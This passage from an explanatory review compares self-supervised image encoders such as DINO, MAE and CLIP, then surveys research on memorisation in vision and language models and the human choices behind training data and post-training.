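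The main test was answering questions about pictures. Fan and colleagues froze each encoder, connected it to the language model Llama 3, and fine-tuned the connection and Llama 3 on the same instruction data. The scores are averages over 16 benchmarks.

| Parameters in the encoder | CLIP | DINO | MAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 52.3 | 49.0 | 49.2 |
| 2 billion | 53.0 | 50.8 | 50.6 |
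| 3 billion | 53.2 | 51.7 | 50.9 |
| 5 billion | 52.5 | 52.8 | 51.5 |
| 7 billion | 53.0 | 53.9 | – |

Captions helped the smaller models, but CLIP stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters, while DINO kept improving and overtook it at 5 billion. DINO's leads at the top of the size range are 0.3 and 0.9 points, which is good evidence that it caught up but weaker evidence that it is better.

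The averages also hide that each model was better at different tasks. At 7 billion parameters, DINO scored 61.5 on the four benchmarks that test mainly visual skills, such as judging distances and spotting details, and CLIP scored 55.4. On the four that involve reading text and charts, CLIP led by 35.3 to 31.4. The DINOv3 results show the same pattern, but here both models were trained on the same images.

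Every model in this test eventually received human language, through Llama and the fine-tuning data. An encoder trained only on images can't name what it distinguishes. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with the words "a dog" and "a cat", whereas DINO needs labelled examples or some later connection to text.

Fan and colleagues also measured whether DINO places two images close together when Llama 3.1 places their captions close together. The match improved with more varied training images, and most when the encoder saw more of them. Larger encoders matched only slightly better. Training on images alone can therefore make a representation more like a language model's, presumably because captions describe the same things that photographs show.

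### Data and scale

In the same experiments, larger networks did better only when they were trained on more varied images. When Fan and colleagues trained DINO on ImageNet instead of web images, its score stayed between 46.0 and 46.4 at every size from 1 to 5 billion parameters.

They then looked for the source of CLIP's advantage in reading text in images. They used an existing vision-language model to select the web images that contained charts, tables or documents, about 1.3% of the total, and trained DINO on those alone. Training still processed 2 billion images, counting repeats, so each selected image was used about 77 times. All the encoders in the next table have 2 billion parameters.

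| Method and training images | Text and charts | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, all images | 36.1 | 53.0 |
| DINO, all images | 26.8 | 50.8 |
| DINO, images with any text (50.3%) | 33.2 | 53.4 |
| DINO, charts and documents (1.3%) | 40.4 | 53.7 |

DINO therefore doesn't need captions to learn features that are useful for reading, as long as it sees enough pages and signs. The comparison isn't quite fair to CLIP, which might also have improved on the smaller sets. About one point of the average in the third row comes from a single mathematics benchmark, where the score jumped from 15.9 to 31.4. Scores on that benchmark varied erratically between models throughout the study. With a score of 15.9 there, DINO would have averaged 52.4 and stayed behind CLIP.

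Longer training can improve classification while making segmentation and depth estimation worse. When the 7-billion-parameter DINO was trained on 8 billion images instead of 2 billion, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 86.0% to 86.5%, but its linear-probe segmentation score fell from 49.1 to 42.1 and its depth error rose from 0.380 to 0.491. Siméoni and colleagues had the same problem in long training runs and addressed it with Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between an image's patches close to those in an earlier copy of the network.

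The Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 did badly at segmentation compared with DINOv3, but so did the 7-billion-parameter DINO from Fan and colleagues. In the DINOv3 comparison, Fan and colleagues' model scored 42.7 on ADE20k, the same as SigLIP 2 and 13 points below DINOv3. It has about as many parameters as DINOv3 and also learned from images alone, so much of DINOv3's lead must come from its training recipe and choice of images. The choice of images also matters for DINOv2, whose developers gathered training images that resembled those in several benchmarks, including ADE20k.

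### Pretraining first or training jointly

Networks can also learn from labels and a self-supervised objective at the same time. Munia, Nayla and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, compared this with the usual sequence of pretraining and then learning from labels. They used eight self-supervised methods and eleven datasets, mostly with ResNet-18, a small image network, and gave the networks between 10% and 100% of the labels. Joint training simply adds the two losses:

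$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{self-supervised}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}.$$

Some of the methods train a network to reverse or identify a change that a program made to a picture. In colourisation, the network restores the colours of a grey picture, and in rotation, it predicts how far the picture was turned. The scores below are accuracy for classification, a measure of overlap for segmentation, and rank correlation with human ratings for image quality.

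| Task | Method | Labels | Pretraining first | Joint training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Colourisation | 100% | 0.509 | 0.910 |
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10) | MAE | 100% | 0.592 | 0.834 |
| Segmenting chest X-rays | Colourisation | 10% | 0.726 | 0.886 |
| Segmenting chest X-rays | Rotation | 100% | 0.920 | 0.594 |
| Classifying disaster photographs from a new dataset | SimCLR | 10% | 0.804 | 0.677 |
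| Rating image quality | DINO | 100% | 0.946 | 0.642 |

Joint training tended to help methods that restore or predict something about the picture, while methods that match views often did better when pretraining came first. The disaster photographs are the clearest case of an encoder trained without labels handling few labels and unfamiliar data better than one trained with them.

The gains from joint training may come from the self-supervised loss or from letting the labels change the encoder, and Munia and colleagues don't separate the two. In most of the tests with pretraining first, the encoder was frozen, so the labels could train only a small network on top. An encoder trained to restore colours may be poorly suited to naming objects, and in joint training the labels may have corrected this with little help from the self-supervised loss. Comparing with a network trained on labels alone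 would show whether they did, but the main results don't include one. In object detection, where the researchers fine-tuned the detector after pretraining, most methods differed by less than 0.005 between the two approaches. This is consistent with the idea that freezing caused much of the difference elsewhere.

When joint training hurts performance, the two losses probably require different features. For instance, quality ratings depend on blur, noise and distortion, and an encoder that learns to match views may have to ignore some of these. But this conflict can't fully explain DINO's drop, because DINO scored excellently on the same task with pretraining alone.

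### Contrastive and masked image models

Researchers had known for some time that the training signal affects what an image network learns. *Which Direction to Choose?* (Kaltampanidis, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas, 2025) summarises earlier comparisons of contrastive and masked models. These comparisons usually count the original DINO as contrastive, although it matches views without negatives. Contrastive models attend to large parts of the picture and capture its overall content, so their frozen features work well for classification. But their attention heads tend to become alike. Masked models such as MAE attend to smaller neighbourhoods and pick up texture, and they usually need fine-tuning to do well.

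In tests of frozen features, Kaltampanidis and colleagues found that MAE was worse than DINO at segmentation, though in some respects the gap was smaller than expected from MAE's reputation. The MAE model had more parameters (86 million to DINO's 21 million) and used larger patches, so model size and resolution may have affected the gap.

In *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them*, Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues (2025) put linear probes on every layer of five vision transformers of the same design. One had learned from class labels, one (CLIP) from captions, one from outlines of image regions, and two (DINOv2 and MAE) from images alone. The best model changed with the task, and sometimes a middle layer gave the best result. They also generated images that strongly activated single neurons. In the late layers, the label-trained model and MAE both seemed to respond to particular textures,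 CLIP to recognisable things and DINOv2 to complex abstract shapes. So a self-supervised model can resemble a label-trained one more than it resembles another self-supervised model. The models had different training data, so their training objectives may not be the only cause of these differences.

The experiment by Fan and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the objective, because their MAE and DINO models were trained on the same images. At 5 billion parameters, MAE scored higher on text and charts (32.7 to 30.2), but DINO scored higher on the mainly visual benchmarks (59.8 to 56.6). MAE has to reconstruct the strokes of a letter, whereas a model trained to match views can ignore any detail missing from one of the crops. The difference would probably be larger with pure view matching, because DINOv2 already includes some masked prediction.

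In *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026) found an unwelcome effect of masking. They applied principal component analysis to the vectors that vision transformers compute for image patches. In models trained with masking, some of the strongest components depended mainly on a patch's position. One separated left from right and another separated top from bottom, almost regardless of what the picture showed.

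To measure this, they compared ImageNet photographs with artificial images made of noise and smooth gradients. Let $P$ be the share of photographs in which a component is positive at a given position, and $Q$ the share of artificial images in which it is positive there. For one position, their score is

$$\text{SI} = \frac{2\,[PQ+(1-P)(1-Q)]}{\sqrt{P^2+(1-P)^2}+\sqrt{Q^2+(1-Q)^2}}.$$

If a component is positive at that position for every image, $P=Q=1$ and the score is 1. If it is always positive for photographs and never for noise, the score is 0. If it is positive half the time for both, the score is about 0.71.

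All six models with a masked objective, including MAE, DINOv2 and DINOv3, had at least two components above 0.75. The original DINO had none, and neither did DeiT3, which learned from class labels. A component that is positive half the time everywhere would score 0.71, only slightly below the cut-off, so exceeding it isn't decisive on its own. The left–right and top–bottom patterns are more convincing, and they appeared only in the masked models. But the other group had just two models, so differences in data or design could still contribute to the result.

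Representing a patch's position helps a model with the training task. Sky is more common at the top of a photograph and grass at the bottom, so a model that predicts one of 256 patches can use the patch's position to rule out many answers. Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues call positional information "noise" because it has nothing to do with what the picture shows. It might still be useful for estimating depth, since the floor of a room is usually near the bottom of the picture.

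They then removed the unwanted components from the frozen vectors with a fixed projection, which needs no training. The table shows the effect on finding the main object in a picture, measured by overlap on the ECSSD dataset, and on ImageNet classification by comparing patches with their nearest neighbours.

| Model | Main object, before and after | ImageNet, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
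| MAE | 71.1, 72.1 | 59.3%, 60.6% |
| CAPI (masked prediction of clusters) | 66.1, 78.1 | 70.8%, 71.3% |
| DINOv2 | 63.9, 72.6 | 82.3%, 82.6% |
| DINOv3 | 29.1, 33.7 | 81.5%, 81.5% |
| DINO (no masking) | 74.3, unchanged | 66.1%, unchanged |

Removing the positional components made some models much better at finding objects but hardly changed classification. DINOv2 classified far better than the original DINO even with those components in place, so the noise that masking causes does limited harm and is no reason to avoid masking.

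DINOv3 scored poorly at finding the main object, even though its segmentation with a linear probe was excellent. The object-finding method, TokenCut, groups patches by the raw similarity of their vectors, so every component affects the grouping, including position. A linear probe can learn to ignore such components. DINOv3 came first when Siméoni and colleagues ran TokenCut on different photographs, with the much larger 7-billion-parameter model and a similarity threshold tuned for each encoder. In one dataset, it correctly located 66.1% of objects, compared with 61.1% for the best version of the original DINO.

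## Memorised examples and human choices in self-supervised training

A network that gets its training examples right may have learned a rule or memorised the answers. Training accuracy doesn't show which, because ordinary image networks are large enough to do either.

### Fitting random labels

The standard demonstration that a network can memorise its training examples comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). They took CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a class drawn at random. No rule connects a photograph to a random label, so a network can get the answers right only by storing them. A network with 1.6 million parameters learned all 50,000 labels, but its accuracy on new photographs was 9.8%, about chance. When trained on the true labels, the same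 network also got 100% of the training set right, and it classified 85.8% of new photographs correctly.

Networks can memorise random labels even in large datasets. On ImageNet, a network learned 95.2% of more than a million labels assigned at random from 1,000 classes. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 also learned their labels when researchers replaced the photographs with random noise.

The labels don't take much space to store. Each one is a random choice among ten classes and contains $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, so all the labels together contain about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per model parameter.

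A supervised network can therefore act as a lookup table of human labels. With real labels it did more than that, since a lookup table couldn't have correctly classified 85.8% of new photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiment rules out explanations of generalisation based on the architecture alone, but doesn't show that deep networks can't generalise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that they generalise so well when they could have memorised everything. Even random labels can teach a network something about images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that pretraining on them sometimes helped with a later task and sometimes hurt.

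### How much a simple classifier can memorise

Labels influence a model much less when its encoder learns without them and only a linear classifier is fitted to them afterwards. *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably* (Bansal, Kaplun and Barak, 2020) repeated the random-label test with three contrastive encoders, SimCLR, AMDIM and MoCoV2. The table compares the accuracy of SimCLR and AMDIM with that of a network trained entirely on labels, both on the CIFAR-10 training set and on new photographs.

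| Method | True labels: training, new | Random labels: training, new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole network trained on labels | 100%, 86% | 100%, 10% |
| SimCLR and a linear classifier | 94%, 92% | 22%, 10% |
| AMDIM and a linear classifier | 94%, 87% | 18%, 10% |

Chance is 10%, so the linear classifiers memorised only a small part of the random labels.

Bansal and colleagues then broke down the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the training set minus accuracy on new examples. They compared ordinary training with a run in which a small share $\eta$ of the labels, usually 5%, was random. Let $A$ be the accuracy on the training set after ordinary training, and $A_\eta$ the accuracy on the same set after the noisy run. Let $W_\eta$ be the accuracy, again after the noisy run, on just those training images that had a wrong label. All three count an answer as correct if it matches the true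 label. With $T$ for the accuracy on new images after ordinary training,

$$A - T \;\le\; [A-A_\eta]_+ + [A_\eta-W_\eta]_+ + [W_\eta-T]_+,$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ turns negative numbers into zero. The inequality always holds, because without the brackets the terms on the right add up to $A-T$. The three terms are the robustness gap, the memorisation gap and the rationality gap. For the SimCLR encoder in the table above, they work out as follows.

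| Accuracy measured on | Value | Drop to the next row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training images, clean labels ($A$) | 93.97% | 0.22 (robustness) |
| Training images, 5% random labels ($A_\eta$) | 93.75% | 0.78 (memorisation) |
| Training images with a wrong label ($W_\eta$) | 92.97% | 0.97 (rationality) |
| New images ($T$) | 92.00% | |

The most informative result is in the third row, where the classifier learned from images with wrong labels and still gave the true class for 93% of them. A network that had memorised its labels would have scored zero.

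The theorem in the paper concerns the memorisation gap. With $n$ labelled examples, it is at most

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{C}{2n}},$$

where $C$ measures how much information about the random labels gets into the classifier's predictions. $C$ can't exceed the amount of information needed to describe the classifier. The size of the encoder doesn't appear at all, so even a billion-parameter encoder would not weaken the bound.

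Counting the classifier's weights gives too loose a bound. SimCLR's encoder outputs 2,048 numbers, so a linear classifier for ten classes has 20,480 weights. With 50,000 labels and 5% noise, even one bit per weight would give a bound of about 9, which is useless for a quantity that can't exceed 1. Bansal and colleagues therefore estimated $C$ from repeated noisy runs. This gave a bound of about 0.16 for the SimCLR example, still twenty times the true gap of 0.008. On ImageNet, their bounds on the whole generalisation gap were 47% to 48%.

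The argument applies only when the encoder learns without labels and then stays frozen, so it doesn't cover BERT after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning on labels changes the encoder. The classifier must also be simple compared with the number of labels, and the robustness and rationality gaps must be small. Bansal and colleagues found small gaps in most of their experiments but did not prove that the gaps are small in general.

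Their example shows why the last condition is needed. A good encoder is altered so that it outputs its usual vector for every training image and zeros for anything else. A linear classifier on top of it does well in training and can't memorise random labels, but is useless on new images. The encoder has memorised which images it trained on, without needing any labels. Its rationality gap would be enormous, so the inequality still holds, but the example shows that the memorisation gap can be small even when the encoder has stored information about its inputs.

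### Recognising a picture from its background

Real encoders store details of individual pictures. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) cut a patch of plain background, such as the water around a black swan, out of a training photograph and tested whether the encoder's vector for the patch could be used to identify the object in the photograph.

Some of this is ordinary correlation, since any model trained on enough photographs of lakes will associate water with water birds. To separate correlation from memorisation, they split ImageNet into three parts and trained one encoder on the first and another on the second. They then gave both encoders a background patch from a photograph in the first part. For each encoder, they found the photographs in the third part whose vectors were closest to the patch's vector, and used the class of those photographs as the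 encoder's prediction. They counted the original photograph as memorised if only the encoder trained on it predicted its class correctly.

For VICReg, this happened with more than 15% of the photographs after 1,000 passes through the data. The reverse, where only the other encoder was right, happened with less than 5% and must be luck. Meehan and colleagues conclude that VICReg had memorised at least 10% of its training set. In four photographs of badgers, the patch led to pictures of the right species, European or American, although ImageNet has a single label for both. The stored information therefore came from the pixels and was more detailed than the human labels.

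The usual tests don't reveal this memorisation. Between 250 and 1,000 passes, Meehan and colleagues' memorisation score more than tripled, while the gap between a linear probe's training and test accuracy changed by only a few points. Increasing the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 photographs made almost no difference to the score. Memorisation varied greatly between methods. VICReg and Barlow Twins memorised the most, and SimCLR memorised not much more than a supervised network, so matching views doesn't necessarily cause memorisation on this scale. Most of these figures come from the output vectors of the projection head, which developers usually discard. The encoder's vectors revealed much less, though Meehan and colleagues could still reconstruct some training pictures from them.

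### Verbatim text in language models

Testing a language model for memorisation is easier, because the model can write out what it has stored. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that they would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted the passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is demanding, since a model that gave every correct token a probability of 80% would reach only $0.8^{50} \approx 0.001\%$.

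By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the passages in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books, but the share varied enormously between books. The next table shows how much of two novels lies within passages that each model would reproduce at least once in a hundred attempts. All three models had trained on Books3.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
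| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B wrote out nearly the whole book of *Harry Potter* from its opening words. Popular books are copied and quoted widely elsewhere on the web, which probably explains part of the difference in memorisation between the novels. As a control, Cooper and colleagues tested books published after the Llama models had finished training. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, no passage came anywhere near the threshold.

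An exact continuation is weaker evidence without such a control. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment in which a small OLMo 2 model was trained again without any exact copies of 1,000 sequences it had memorised. The new model could still complete more than 60% of them word for word. Near-copies left in the data could explain much of this, and *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that near-copies should count as training data, since the model was trained on their content. Some of the remaining sequences could be completed because they are predictable. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OLMo 3 32B completed 1.6% of a set of Python functions almost verbatim, but a reference model with less exposure to them completed 1.2%.

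How often a model reproduces its training text also depends on the prompt. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) searched the complete training data of three models, including OLMo 3 32B, for matches with the models' output. When the prompt was the start of a training document, 9.0% to 13.6% of outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from anywhere in the data, though only 1.0% to 2.2% continued with the document's own next 50 tokens. When the prompt was an everyday sentence that wasn't in the data, less than 1% of outputs contained such a match. With no prompt, 41.4% of OLMo 3's outputs contained one, and these were mostly code and programming exercises.

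These figures come from next-token models, and masked models seem to memorise less. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that T5, which fills in deleted stretches of text, memorised about a tenth as much as next-token models of similar size. However, the tests differed, since T5 had to fill every gap in a passage correctly, while the next-token models had to continue a passage.

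Developers can also reduce recitation by changing the loss. Apertus, an open language model, was trained with the Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training targets. The model still learned to write, but *Apertus* (2025) reports that it showed no verbatim recall of test passages that its developers had put into the training data up to 128 times.

### Storage and rules in the same network

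A model can store only a limited amount. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated this limit by training small GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter, and more data didn't raise the total. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model could store 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that trained on around 7 terabytes of text, almost 2,000 times as much. For the smaller version of BERT, the same rate would allow about 0.12 bits per training word.

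With real text, models at first stored individual passages. Once the dataset outgrew their capacity, they stored less about each passage and began to predict new text better. Morris and colleagues had removed all duplicates from their data, and when the dataset was large enough, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. Datasets used in practice contain many duplicates, which is one reason large models can still recite some texts.

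A network may need to learn a rule and also memorise exceptions to it. English verbs mostly follow a rule ("jump", "jumped"), but "went" has to be memorised. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) turned this into a problem they could solve mathematically in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. Each example $x$ is a list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, the label follows a fixed rule, the sign of $w_\star^\top x$. Otherwise the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the network has to memorise it.

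Suppose 100 of 1,000 training examples have coin-toss labels. About half of those labels match the rule by chance, so a network that has learned only the rule gets about 950 training examples right, and every new one. A lookup table gets all 1,000 right but is no better than chance on new examples. Farné and colleagues showed that a single network with enough spare parameters can memorise the exceptions and still learn the rule. In the simpler networks they analysed, there is often a trade-off, because the settings that work best for the rule make the network fail to memorise some exceptions. The trade-off was much weaker in deeper networks that learned their own representations of CIFAR-10 images.

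Recalling memorised examples and solving new problems may depend on some of the same parts of a network. *Reason to Rote* (2025) traced the internal connections behind each ability in language models that had memorised wrong answers to reasoning problems. The connections for solving new problems appeared to be a subset of those for recalling the wrong answers, so the models seem to have built memorisation on top of a general method. The claim that a self-supervised model stores its training examples is therefore true of only some of what it has learned. *Harry Potter* is stored in Llama 3.1 70B, but stored sentences don't explain how models judged phrases like "a beautiful five days" after researchers had removed every example they could find.

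### The choice of text and pictures

People still make many decisions when a model is trained without labels. They write the text, take the photographs, and choose which text and photographs to train the model on.

ImageNet's creators searched the web for pictures of each category and paid people to check that the pictures matched. Self-supervised training on ImageNet doesn't use the category names, but it does use pictures chosen to match them, most of which show one main object. This helps contrastive learning, in which the loss pushes the representations of two crops of the same photograph together. Two crops of a photograph of a dog will probably both show parts of the dog, whereas two crops of a street might show a bicycle and a shop window. In 2020 Purushwalkam and Gupta found that contrastive methods benefited from a clean, object-centred collection like ImageNet. The resulting representations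 worked well for partly hidden objects but poorly across changes of viewpoint, which cropping doesn't imitate.

Web images are much less tidy. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) describes a set of 2 billion in which product pictures and pages of text are far too common for general training. But other work suggests that models can still learn well from such data. Fan and colleagues' encoders learned from web images and, at the largest sizes, matched or beat CLIP. For video, *V-JEPA 2* (2025) found that filtering an uncurated training collection raised the model's average score by only 1.4 points.

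Selection can matter much more for a particular skill. For instance, Fan and colleagues' encoder became much better at reading tasks when they trained it only on charts and documents. People can also choose a selection rule and have a computer apply it, instead of selecting images by hand. In *Understanding Ice Crystal Habit Diversity with Self-Supervised Learning* (2025), an automatic procedure picked a balanced set of 1.2 million images from about three times as many pictures of ice crystals, and the smaller set produced a better model.

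Text goes through similar filters. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three. Nobody labelled the words in those pages, but readers' votes determined which pages the model saw. For FineWeb-Edu, a later collection, researchers asked a language model to grade web pages for educational value and kept the better ones, which improved scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. People therefore influence what a language model learns even when it is trained only to predict the next word.

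### Augmentations and captions

In contrastive learning, people also decide which changes to a picture the model should ignore. This choice can strongly affect what the model learns. In the experiments with rendered objects, an encoder trained with small crops as the only change learned the background colour and almost nothing about the object.

That result doesn't hold for every method and amount of data. In 2024 Moutakanni and colleagues trained DINOv2 with cropping as the only augmentation, without resizing the crops. Given enough training images, it still learned excellent representations, though it learned from masked prediction as well as from matching crops. Hand-picked colour changes seem to make up for a shortage of data and to be unnecessary at large scale. Cropping is still a human choice, but it relies only on the general assumption that the parts of a picture belong together.

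Captions are a more direct form of human input. CLIP learned from 400 million images paired with text from the web. The captions don't come from a fixed list, but each records what somebody thought worth mentioning about a picture, so CLIP isn't evidence of what a model can learn without human descriptions. Captions gave only the smaller encoders an advantage in Fan and colleagues' comparison, but they also connect pictures to words, which images alone can't do.

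### What happens after pretraining

A chatbot goes through further training that depends much more directly on people. In OpenAI's 2022 method for InstructGPT, people wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them. Other people then ranked the model's own answers, and a second round of training made it produce more of the kind they preferred. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Developers now also train models with ratings from other models and with automatic checks, such as running the code a model writes.

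So a chatbot has learned from human judgements, even if its pretraining used none. The stages can be hard to separate from outside. Cooper and colleagues tested models that continue text, not chatbots, but *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, had already had some training after pretraining. Barmina and colleagues studied only models straight from pretraining, and warn that later training could make recitation either more or less common. Li and Subramani had to test models from before and after instruction training to learn that some findings carry over, such as how well probes can read a word's inflection.
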